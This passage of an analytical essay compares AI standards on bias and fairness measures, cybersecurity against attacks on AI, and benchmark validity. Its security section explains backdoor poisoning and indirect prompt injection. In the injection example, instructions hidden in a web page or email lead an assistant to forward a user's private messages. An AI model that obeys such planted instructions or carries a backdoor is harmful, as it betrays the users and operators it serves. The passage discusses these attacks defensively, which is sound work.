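Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not recommend how to resolve the conflict. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A standard that accurately reflected this research would describe for companies the conditions under which the measures conflict, and would leave the choice between them to someone with a reason for choosing one.

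### Measures without a method for choosing

SC 42 first addressed bias in a technical report, TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC, November 2021). The 39-page report covers every stage of a system's life. It defines 23 types of bias, according to *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023), a presentation by a delegate to the ISO/IEC and European committees. About eight of the report's pages deal with where bias comes from and three with how to assess it.

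The clause on assessment has headings for four measures of fairness:

| Heading in TR 24027 | What has to be equal |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds | FPR and FNR |
| Equality of opportunity | FNR |
| Demographic parity | Share of each group that gets a positive result |
| Predictive equality | FPR |

Predictive parity (equal PPV), which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, has no heading of its own. Even without it, the four measures in the table conflict. If the invented program has an FPR of 17.5% and an FNR of 30% in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds, equality of opportunity and predictive equality. But it rates about 44% of group A and 28% of group B as high-risk, so it fails demographic parity. When the groups' base rates differ, a program can satisfy all four only if it rates reoffenders and non-reoffenders as high-risk equally often, which would make it useless.

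No heading in TR 24027 covers this conflict or how to choose a measure. The closest is "Acceptance criteria", in a later clause on treating bias. TR 24027 is a technical report, so it could only have contained a warning to companies about the conflict anyway.

ISO/IEC's next document, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791, October 2024), is a technical specification, so it could have contained a requirement. It applies to two common tasks, sorting cases into categories and predicting numbers, and covers the identification of stakeholders, acceptance criteria, testing, and techniques for changing the data or the training. Its table of contents includes neither measures of fairness nor conflicts between them. A diagram in Smith lists TR 24027 as the source of bias "terms, metrics, methods" for the draft of TS 12791, so users who need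 a measure have to go back to the older report.

In *Standardised bias?*, the legal scholars Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue that TS 12791 and a European technical report on data quality both avoid directly addressing what bias is and how companies should correct it. They attribute this to disagreement over the concept, even among technical experts.

Other standards bodies have nevertheless adopted these texts. CEN approved TS 12791 in October 2024 for an initial three years, with a review after two years to decide whether it should become a European Standard. Singapore issued TR 24027 as a national technical reference in 2026, according to Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026).

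### Unwanted by whom?

The European draft, prEN 18283, is meant to become a harmonised standard for Article 10 of the AI Act, which concerns data. JTC 21's working group on engineering aspects is responsible for it. The project began in November 2024, and the German edition is dated November 2026. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the draft covers the assessment and treatment of bias, which "includes bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The provider develops the system and the deployer uses it.

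TR 24027 defines bias neutrally, as a "systematic difference in treatment" of objects, people or groups. By that definition, a spam filter is biased against spam. Standards writers therefore need to separate the differences a system is supposed to make from those that are a problem, which ISO/IEC call "unwanted". The titles and headings of the two ISO/IEC documents do not specify who has to find a bias unwanted, whereas the European scope names the companies that make and use the system.

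Chouldechova compared what happened to black and white defendants, regardless of what Northpointe wanted. EU equality law also focuses on the person affected. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student thesis, quotes the law's definition of direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another "in a comparable situation" because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Neither definition requires the employer or authority to have wanted the difference.

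In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, according to Deman, the tax authorities used an algorithm that treated an applicant's nationality as a risk factor and gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. The authorities then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. If a specification lists nationality as an input, the deployer can hardly claim that the resulting difference in treatment was unwanted.

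Facebook's job advertisements are a less clear-cut case. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers but only 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, saw this as the system working as intended, arguing that its algorithms simply look for the people most interested in an advertisement. The French equality regulator called the result discriminatory in October 2025, as a Dutch human rights body had done in February.

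The scope of prEN 18283 can also be read more generously. It "includes" unwanted bias, so it does not exclude other kinds, and it places the subject "in the context of the AI Act". Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to prohibited discrimination. It makes no exception for biases that a provider wants.

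*How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for public equality bodies, includes both readings of "unwanted bias". Mittelstadt writes that the phrase suggests the standard is about biases linked to inequality and discrimination, but also that whether a bias is unwanted depends on the preferences of the provider or deployer. He advises equality bodies to pay close attention to how providers decide this, because the decision may itself be biased.

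In February 2026, the newsletter from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 paraphrased the scope more narrowly, describing the document as addressing bias "not intended by the AI provider or AI deployer", without the word "includes". The change from "unwanted" to "not intended" also matters, because a bias can be unintended without being unwanted. Suppose a hiring tool marks down career breaks because they correlated with poor performance in past data, which disadvantages people who took parental leave. The employer never intended that, but may be content with it once the tool saves money.

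Even on the narrow reading, a company could not use the standard to excuse a bias it wants. A wanted bias would fall outside the presumption of conformity, and equality law would apply in any case. The practical risk is that engineers who work from the standard will test only for the biases their own specification describes as a problem.

A standard's scope can instead refer to the people affected. According to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, SC 42 was voting in February 2026 on whether to start TS 26312, a specification on bias in healthcare. Its proposed scope covers models that are less accurate for certain demographic groups or that may "unfairly disadvantage" them. The word "unfairly" still needs interpretation, but a hospital cannot avoid the question of fairness by pointing to its own specification.

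### What the European draft requires

The public enquiry on prEN 18283 opened in October 2026, so the text can still change. According to an opinion article by Napolitano (2026), *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, the draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise all measures of bias at once.

The provider must first identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. For each risk it chooses a measure, justifies the choice, and sets its tolerance for error before testing. All of this goes into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. In testing, a system is presumed unacceptable until the results show otherwise.

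| Document | Measures of fairness | The conflict | How to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24027 (2021), technical report | Four under their own headings | No heading | No heading |
| TS 12791 (2024), technical specification | No heading | No heading | No heading; has a clause on acceptance criteria |
| prEN 18283 (2026), enquiry draft, as Napolitano describes it | Provider selects | Acknowledged | Provider chooses and justifies a measure for each risk |

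If this description is right, the European draft preserves the 2016 finding better than the earlier documents do. The requirement to start from the Charter also makes up for much of the weakness in the scope, since a provider must consider ethnic origin even if its specification doesn't mention it.

The choice of measure can still decide the outcome. Suppose the provider of the invented program sets a tolerance of five percentage points. The program passes if the provider chooses PPV or FNR, which are the same for both groups, and fails if it chooses FPR, where the gap is 13 points. The provider sets the tolerance itself, as it does with robustness thresholds. The bias draft is stricter about timing than the robustness draft, which lets a company look at a baseline result before setting a threshold. But a provider that knows the base rates and has seen its model's performance during development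 can often predict which measure will give the most favorable result.

A written justification makes the choice of fairness measure harder to hide. In the prison example, a provider would have to explain why it considered equally reliable ratings more important than giving innocent people the same risk of a wrong rating. But the public may never read that explanation. Napolitano points out that the bias profile is shared only between the provider and the authorities, and that people have no right to know in advance which measure a provider chose.

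Equality bodies are one check on this. Under Article 77 of the Act, equality bodies designated by their governments can request a system's documentation and, if it is insufficient, ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. The bias profile would show them which measures and tolerances to question. They would still need a reason to examine a particular system, and they won't get one from rejected applicants who don't suspect bias and so don't complain.

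The draft also requires ("shall") tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends ("should") testing its effects in the real world. This difference could matter a lot. If a hiring tool recommends men and women at the same rate but recruiters follow its advice more often for men, a test of the output would not detect the disparity.

### The four-fifths rule

While the result of 2016 kept its main qualification in at least one draft standard, an older American rule lost most of its own qualifications without any help from a standards committee. In 1978 four US federal agencies issued guidelines on how employers select staff. For each race, sex and ethnic group, an employer calculates the share of applicants it selects, then compares this with the group that has the highest share:

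> Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

The agencies would generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure put the group at a disadvantage. An employer that selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

The rule helped officials decide which cases deserved a closer look. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if it was based on small numbers. A low ratio did not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer could still defend the procedure by showing that it was relevant to the job.

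The hedges about numbers are important because the ratio doesn't account for sample size. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. An employer that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Computer scientists turned the rule into a definition of disparate impact, the American legal term for unintentional discrimination through a neutral policy. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman et al., 2015) treats a dataset as having disparate impact if the ratio is 0.8 or lower. This made the concept easy to program, and fairness researchers applied the ratio to tasks that have nothing to do with hiring.

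Watkins, McKenna and Chen criticised this in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022). They argue that researchers took one part of disparate impact law and called it "disparate impact". The resulting measure includes a judgement about what is acceptable that was not in the original rule, and it leaves out the legal context that limited the rule. They also surveyed popular software for measuring fairness and found that it had spread the problem by building in the rule. An engineer who gets a ratio of 0.85 from such software might well conclude that the system is legally safe, although the 1978 guidelines do not guarantee that.

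Their criticism is convincing because the missing parts change the result. Outside hiring, the ratio can also hide large differences. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, but the second group is rejected five times as often, at 10% against 2%. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a perfect predictor has a ratio of 0.4, while a program that selects at random has a ratio of about 1. A low ratio is still a reason to investigate, as the agencies intended, because it can reveal that past discrimination has shaped the base rates.

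The European and ISO/IEC texts do not appear to have adopted the rule. Neither TR 24027 nor TS 12791 has a heading for it, and a common threshold of 80% would not fit the system Napolitano describes, in which each provider sets its own tolerances. But a provider that has to justify its tolerance may still choose the rule's 0.8 because it is well known and already in the software. EU equality law has no general threshold of this kind, so an auditor should not accept the rule's popularity as a justification.

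Other standards do set thresholds. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes a fairness standard, apparently from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, that starts with a questionnaire about the risk of bias and then sets thresholds for identifying unfair bias, so that developers have benchmarks for testing. It would be easy to add a four-fifths threshold to a standard of this type, but much harder to include the qualifications that came with it in 1978.

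### What a committee can settle

JTC 21 has a strong argument for leaving the choice to providers. Whether a difference in treatment is discrimination depends on the law, the situation and the justification, and a court has the final say. Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma in which a standards body arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer such questions itself, while agreement among all the interests involved may be impossible. The Commission asked for "procedures for detecting and addressing biases", which is a more modest task than defining discrimination.

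Standards bodies have usually handled moral concepts this way. Mittelstadt cites ISO 26000, on social responsibility, whose drafters followed the consensus in existing laws and international agreements. The guide therefore tells equality bodies not to expect the AI standards to settle whether a gap in performance is discriminatory. Deman similarly concludes that the Act itself regulates bias as a technical matter and leaves the legal assessment to existing equality law.

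EU law gives drafters little guidance on what fairness means. Davis and Schwemer examined four EU laws that govern AI, and in their paper's abstract they call the meaning of fairness as a legal term unclear (Legal Theory Blog, *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026). *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for naming no specific measures and proposes a framework of fairness criteria that companies can calculate. Such a framework would make systems easier to compare, but if it required a single measure for all of them, the committee would be making the choice that the researchers of 2016 left open.

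The committee could leave the judgement to courts without defining the standard's scope by what companies want. It could replace "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" with the wording of Article 10, which legislators have already agreed on. According to Leiden University's *Experts call for fairer AI recruitment during BIAS Project panel at CPDP* (2026), speakers on a panel that included Smith at a 2026 data protection conference said that bias in recruitment is not only a technical issue. They called for worker representatives, equality bodies and affected communities to help write the standards.

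The committee could also require providers to report the base rate, PPV, FPR and FNR for each group, whichever measure they choose to be judged by. An auditor could check that the bias profile includes these figures without deciding whether any gap is unlawful, and an equality body could see how the provider's choice of measure affected each group. Providers would need to know which group each person in the test data belongs to, but the Act allows them, under certain conditions, to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

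Companies may resist this, because almost every imperfect system would then show at least one unequal figure. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise observed that, outside a few special cases, anyone can find a natural reason to criticise a risk score as biased. If the standard included the formula next to the reporting requirement, readers could work out how much of a gap follows from the base rates and the provider's choice of measure, and ask the provider to explain the rest.

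## Attacks on AI systems: from a taxonomy of limits to cybersecurity requirements

Almost everyone agrees that a secure AI system is one that attackers cannot manipulate, though people disagree about what a fair system would look like. Researchers do not know how to build a system that secure. Standards bodies have written security requirements for AI anyway, using the same research in documents that differ greatly in how binding they are.

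### NIST's catalogue of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes the known types of attack on AI systems and the limits of the defences. NIST published it in March 2025 as voluntary guidance, the latest edition of NIST AI 100-2 that year. Vassilev works at NIST and Oprea at Northeastern University. Two of the other authors came from Cisco, and two from the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. NIST guidance needs no vote, so the authors could keep a caveat without majority support.

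Researchers posted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, and the report covers a selection. Its authors first separate predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. They then classify attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of the system's life, and what the attacker knows and controls. Most attacks belong to one of four broad types:

| Type | What the attacker does | What the NIST report says about defences |
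|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | Many failed against stronger attacks; the better ones cost accuracy and computing power |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model | Developers can usually notice crude attacks, but targeted ones are very hard to stop |
| Privacy | Extracts training data, hidden instructions or details of the model | Defences against the theft of hidden instructions are unproven |
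| Misuse | Gets a generative model to produce output its developer tried to block | The models of 2024 were still highly vulnerable |

Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under certain conditions. Nobody has comparable proofs for the machine learning methods in common use, so most defences are, in the report's words, "empirical and limited in nature", and a new attack may defeat them. The report does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the application.

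Even this careful summary leaves out some detail. Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, among three kinds of defence that "have proven to be resilient". They warn that it takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on clean data, but they give no figure for how resilient it is. A reader who sees the word "resilient" might expect better results than Athalye and colleagues found in 2018, when the better of the two adversarially trained models they attacked got only 47% of images right under attack.

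### From a British code to a European Standard

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development in 2023. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published research it had commissioned, including literature reviews, and asked for comments on a draft code of practice. The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* explains that DSIT already intended to take the code to a global standards body.

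DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 replies, mostly from organisations. Four-fifths of respondents supported the plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each of the 12 principles in the draft. These figures measure agreement with the goals, and a company can support designing AI systems for security without knowing whether any defence would make them secure.

The UK government published the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025 as a voluntary document. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April, and adopted a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. The code's central requirement on attacks is that developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025)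 repeats this requirement unchanged. It even keeps a sentence explaining that one group of users has its own definition because of what "the voluntary Code" expects.

EN 304 223 has more force than the earlier version, though the wording is the same. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Following it is still voluntary, but a customer can now write a European Standard into a contract. The standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission addressed its standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI's text has no annex mapping it to the Act.

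EN 304 223 lists 25 references, including government guidance, company frameworks and other standards, but no original research papers. It cites the 2023 edition of NIST AI 100-2, although the new edition had been out for more than eight months. The citation appears only under the principle on evaluating threats. The principle that contains the word "withstand" has 12 references, but the NIST report is not among them. A developer who looks up the sources for that requirement is therefore not directed to the report that explains why it is so hard to meet.

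### Poisoned training data

An attacker can make a spam filter less accurate overall by feeding it large amounts of misleading training data. The developer will usually notice, because accuracy falls in ordinary tests. A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds training examples with a particular mark and a chosen label, and the model learns to connect the two. Suppose an image classifier gets 95% of 10,000 test images right before the attack. If none of those images carries the mark, it may still get 95% right afterward, in which case the test would not reveal the backdoor.

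Developers can try to filter out poisoned examples before training. Vassilev and colleagues report that filters work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. A more basic obstacle, they write, is that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack. A model learns that a yellow sticker means "speed limit" the same way it learns that a red octagon means "stop".

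A filter that removes 95% of poisoned training examples could work well against an attack meant to damage the whole model, but be useless against one meant to change its answer for one particular input. Suppose a training set has a million examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, and the filter also wrongly removes 1% of the clean ones. It discards 950 poisoned and 9,990 clean examples, and leaves 50 poisoned ones behind. Fifty are probably too few to damage the whole model, but an attacker who wants to change a single answer may need only a handful.

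EN 304 223 deals with this rather well. Developers, operators and those who control the data "shall" apply checks and sanitisation, which ETSI define as cleaning and validating data. This provision does not imply that the checks will find everything. A separate provision requires developers to document where they got public data, how they obtained it and how they use it, because people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

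The doubt expressed by "if at all" is the reason for the requirement, though most committees would probably have put the phrase in a note or left it out. If researchers later discover that someone poisoned a popular website, a developer can check its records to see whether it used the site. An auditor can also check the records without judging whether any filter works.

However, ETSI recommends, but does not require, recording the address of each page and the date and time of collection. A developer who wrote "public websites, collected in 2025" could argue that this meets the requirement, but would have no way to tell whether they had collected the poisoned pages.

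Vassilev and colleagues also suggest that dataset publishers release cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints of files. If an attacker buys an expired web domain and replaces the images on it, the new files won't match the published hashes. Hashes protect only against changes made after the publisher computed them, because data that was already poisoned has a valid hash. ETSI requires hashes for model components that developers share, but does not expressly require them for training data.

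### Manipulated inputs

Researchers can offer a few guarantees against evasion attacks. Some come from formal proofs and others from randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. A program can use how often that answer comes up to calculate a distance within which no perturbation will change it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the method typically gives such a guarantee for only some of the test inputs. They call building a model that resists evasion and stays accurate "an open problem".

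Generative models have an additional weakness because they receive data and instructions through the same channel. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or email, and an assistant that reads the text for a user may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The NIST report describes several defences, such as training models to trust some sources more than others, but adds that none fully protects against all known techniques. It also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Making the behaviour rarer therefore cannot guarantee that no prompt will trigger it, although the result does not give attackers a way to find such a prompt.

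The report therefore suggests designing the surrounding system on the assumption that an attack will sometimes succeed. For example, an email assistant might be allowed to read messages and draft replies, but not send them. If an attacker tricks it, the user sees a strange draft and deletes it. An assistant that can send email could forward the user's private messages before anyone notices.

In light of this research, the word "withstand" in EN 304 223 is far too broad. ETSI do not specify the type of attack, its strength or what the attacker knows. The phrase "under any circumstances" in the ISO/IEC definition of robustness has the same problem, but "withstand" is part of a requirement. Taken literally, that requires something researchers cannot deliver. A more generous reader could stress the word "designed" and accept a serious attempt. An auditor would have to choose between these readings,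 perhaps with the help of TS 104 216, ETSI's separate guidance on assessing conformity.

Other provisions are closer to the research. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, as in the email example. If developers identify a security threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users, so companies have to pass on the caveat that a threat remains. But this depends on developers admitting that they have not resolved the threat, and the duty to "withstand" attacks gives them a reason not to.

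The European draft prEN 18282 covers both subjects as well:

| Source | Poisoned training data | Manipulated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Research, as NIST AI 100-2 summarises it | Filters miss stealthy attacks; guarantees exist only under narrow assumptions | Guarantees for small changes to some inputs; no full protection against prompt injection |
| Advice in NIST AI 100-2 (voluntary) | Check data and where it came from; limit the damage a bad model can do | Test with attacks; design for failure |
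| EN 304 223 | Shall check and clean data; shall document public sources | Shall ensure systems are designed to withstand attacks; shall limit permissions |
| Scope and headings of prEN 18282 (draft) | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, "where appropriate"; tests of resistance to poisoning | The same five kinds of measure; tests that consider the attacker's knowledge |

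### Are there "objective criteria"?

prEN 18282 could become the most powerful of these texts, because JTC 21 is writing it as a harmonised standard for Article 15 of the AI Act. It went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards list a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. Lithuania's standards body took comments from 15 May to 14 July.

According to its scope, the standard provides "objective criteria to enable decisions" on whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". An engineer could reasonably expect it to include a test of whether defences are adequate.

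The Commission does not seem to have asked for objective criteria. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the proposal that started the project, quotes the Commission's request for "suitable organisational and technical solutions" to ensure that AI systems are resilient. The quoted request does not mention objective criteria for judging those solutions, but the committee's proposed scope does. The scope also promises less than the Commission requested, because it covers solutions "aimed at ensuring" cybersecurity.

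The sentence promising objective criteria may not stay in the project's scope. DIN has two catalogue pages for the project, one with the sentence and one without it. The page without it is undated, so it could show an older scope or a newer one.

Research can supply such criteria for some goals. A hash check shows whether a dataset has changed since its publication. To measure resistance to small changes to an image, a company can report the share of test images for which randomised smoothing guarantees that the answer stays the same for changes up to a stated distance.

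There is even a criterion for poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues mention defences that divide the training data into separate parts and train a model on each. The models then vote. If every example goes into one part only, adding one poisoned example can corrupt at most one model. Let a be the number of votes for the winning answer and b the number for the runner-up. Each corrupted model can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The answer therefore cannot change as long as the number of poisoned examples, k, satisfies:

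> k < (a − b) / 2

With 100 models and a vote of 70 to 30, k must be below 20, so the answer is safe against 19 poisoned examples, whatever the attacker puts in them. But 19 is about 0.002% of a million training examples, and each model learns from a hundredth of the data, which will often make it less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues find the results for such guaranteed defences encouraging, but say that more research is needed before developers can use these defences on very large models.

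A committee also can't use the formula to decide whether safety against 19 poisoned examples is adequate. That depends on how easily an attacker can add examples and how much harm a wrong answer does. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans may consider 19 plenty, while a company that collects images from the public web may not. NIST left this judgement to organisations. The European committee can do the same, but providers would then set the criterion for adequacy through their own risk assessments.

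No criterion exists for deciding whether a system meets broader goals, such as preventing evasion or prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues write that the lack of reliable benchmarks makes published results on defences against evasion and poisoning "routinely incomparable". They add that a defence must also withstand attacks nobody has thought of yet. As with the robustness tests in the ISO/IEC draft, a measured success rate depends on which attacks the tester tried and how well the tester carried them out.

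ETSI's *Security Testing of AI*, a technical report of July 2024, has a clause on "test adequacy criteria", including how much of a network the tests cover. For example, a set of test images might activate 98% of a network's artificial neurons. This measure is objective and may reveal gaps in the testing, but a high figure is weak evidence that a defence works, because none of the images needs to be an attack.

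The committee has left little space for solving these problems. In the table of contents published by iTeh Standards, the subclause "Acceptance criteria" starts on the same page as four other headings, so it takes up less than a page. That is enough space for a good rule on setting criteria, such as requiring the provider to choose them before testing, but hardly enough for a separate criterion for each attack and type of system.

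### The security engineers' reply

Security engineers may find this too strict, because they routinely work with imperfect measures. An insurer can sensibly require a lock even though burglars can pick most locks, and a company can require a spam filter even though some spam gets through. Similarly, requiring companies to apply and monitor a defence does not imply that the defence always works. If standards bodies waited for proofs, companies would have no specific duties in the meantime, which would benefit attackers most.

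The NIST report contains some evidence for this view. Researchers studying a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages for which the detector's result was uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the sophisticated methods of the research literature. A defence that an expert can defeat may still stop attackers like these. Vassilev and colleagues similarly say that testing can make a successful attack harder than would-be attackers can manage or are willing to attempt.

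The argument is sound, but it only defends requirements that ask companies to do something. Some of the provisions fit this description and others do not:

| Text | Wording | Does the reply cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223, training data | "Shall" apply checks and sanitisation | Yes, it requires an action |
| EN 304 223, public data | "Shall" document the sources | Yes, and it gives the doubt as the reason |
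| EN 304 223, attacks | "Shall ensure" systems are designed to "withstand" them | Only if "designed" means a serious attempt |
| EN 304 223, logging | "Shall" log system and user actions | Yes |
| EN 304 223, monitoring | "Should" analyse the logs and watch for changes in behaviour | Only partly, since a company may decide not to |
| prEN 18282, solutions | "Aimed at ensuring" cybersecurity | Yes |
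| prEN 18282, criteria | "Objective criteria" for whether a solution is adequate | Only for narrow goals |

The monitoring provisions are the most awkward for the engineers, whose case for accepting imperfect defences depends on somebody noticing when one fails. ETSI mentions data poisoning among the things that log analysis might reveal, but EN 304 223 only recommends the analysis. A company could therefore log everything its system does, never read the logs and still claim conformity. Where a defence is known to be incomplete, the standard needs to require log analysis by changing "should" to "shall".

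ETSI does acknowledge, in a provision on reviewing infrastructure, that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls. This is accurate, but it appears in a different clause from the duty to withstand attacks and does not limit that duty.

JTC 21's drafters come closer to the engineers' position. They define detection, for example, as a measure "intended to" identify attacks, so a measure that misses an attack can still meet the definition. One of four principles in the draft's introduction states that it is impossible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Another states that some techniques are not mature enough for every system, and that providers who cannot reasonably use one "can" apply alternative measures if they justify them in the technical documentation.

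These hedges are excellent, but they are in the introduction, which is informative under the drafting rules, while the scope, which promises objective criteria, is normative. The drafters write that the document "needs to be interpreted" according to the principles, which is not one of the set verbal forms for a requirement. They also use "can", which expresses possibility, where a permission would need "may". A provider that relies on an alternative measure might therefore have to argue about whether the standard allows it.

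Where the hedges appear could matter in a dispute. Suppose the Commission cites the standard, a provider's filter meets the acceptance criteria, and an attacker then poisons the training data with a method the tests did not include. The provider would cite the normative statement that meeting the criteria shows the solution was adequate. The authority would have to show otherwise, and could cite the introduction only as an aid to interpretation. It might have a better argument under the Act itself. As the Commission notes in its request, the Act's requirements apply in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a solution that was adequate when tested may no longer be adequate once researchers publish a better attack.

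JTC 21 could prevent much of this dispute when it deals with the enquiry comments. It could move the sentence about guarantees into the scope and limit the promised criteria to goals the provider has defined, such as resisting a stated attack at a stated strength. ETSI could make a similar change in the next version of EN 304 223. The standard already requires developers and operators to analyse threats, so their duty could be to withstand the attacks they identify, to a level they document and test.

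## Benchmark testing: NIST guidance that keeps the researchers' doubts

A duty to document and test a level of security helps only if the test measures the right thing. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. They use the scores to estimate qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. A large review in November 2025 found that many designers of AI benchmarks had neglected it. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, published two months later, turns many of the same doubts into advice.

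### How 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model screened out off-topic papers, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark. For every paper, an expert recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, how its authors chose and scored the tasks, and what they claimed.

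| What the experts found | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The authors define what they measure | 78.2% |
| The authors give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The authors compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| The authors report uncertainty or use statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The choice of tasks can subtly distort a score. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

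The experts considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. Since 21.8% of the benchmarks have no definition, those with contested definitions make up about 37% of all benchmarks, and about 59% of all benchmarks lack an agreed definition. But in their recommendations, Bean and colleagues write of 47.8% "of benchmarks". They also put convenience sampling (using whatever data is easy to get) at 27.0%, although their results show that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% partly. The paper itself dropped these qualifications between its results and its recommendations, with no committee involved. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation research, repeats the 27%.

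The figures are also less precise than they look. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a definition is contested is partly a matter of opinion. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, some of which are influential.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A test may still be good even if its paper doesn't justify it. Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to be generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, although its creators did no error analysis and kept no questions secret. They object only to treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

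They end with eight recommendations, each with a checklist, and do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item. Authors should publish the completed checklist and explain what they skipped.

### What AI 800-2 does with these recommendations

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released an initial public draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They are mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, buy or test AI systems.

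The draft has nine practices, from defining an objective to reporting the result. The comparison below is based on descriptions of these practices in the comments NIST received and in the journalist Kristen Smith's article *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026).

| Recommendation in the review | Counterpart in AI 800-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Document what the evaluation measures and how people will use the result | Adopted, with the intended use added |
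| Justify that the benchmark measures it | Document whether the benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy | Adopted, but the job passes from the benchmark's author to its user |
| Prepare for contamination (models having seen the questions in training) | Consider contamination when choosing a benchmark, and be careful about internet access | Adopted |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report confidence intervals or standard errors | Adopted |
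| Control for unrelated skills, such as following a format | Check how sensitive the score is to the wording of prompts | Softened |
| Analyse errors | Debug the evaluation; releasing transcripts is an "emerging" practice | Softened |
| Choose representative questions; explain reused ones | Practices cover choosing a benchmark, not building one | Mostly out of scope |

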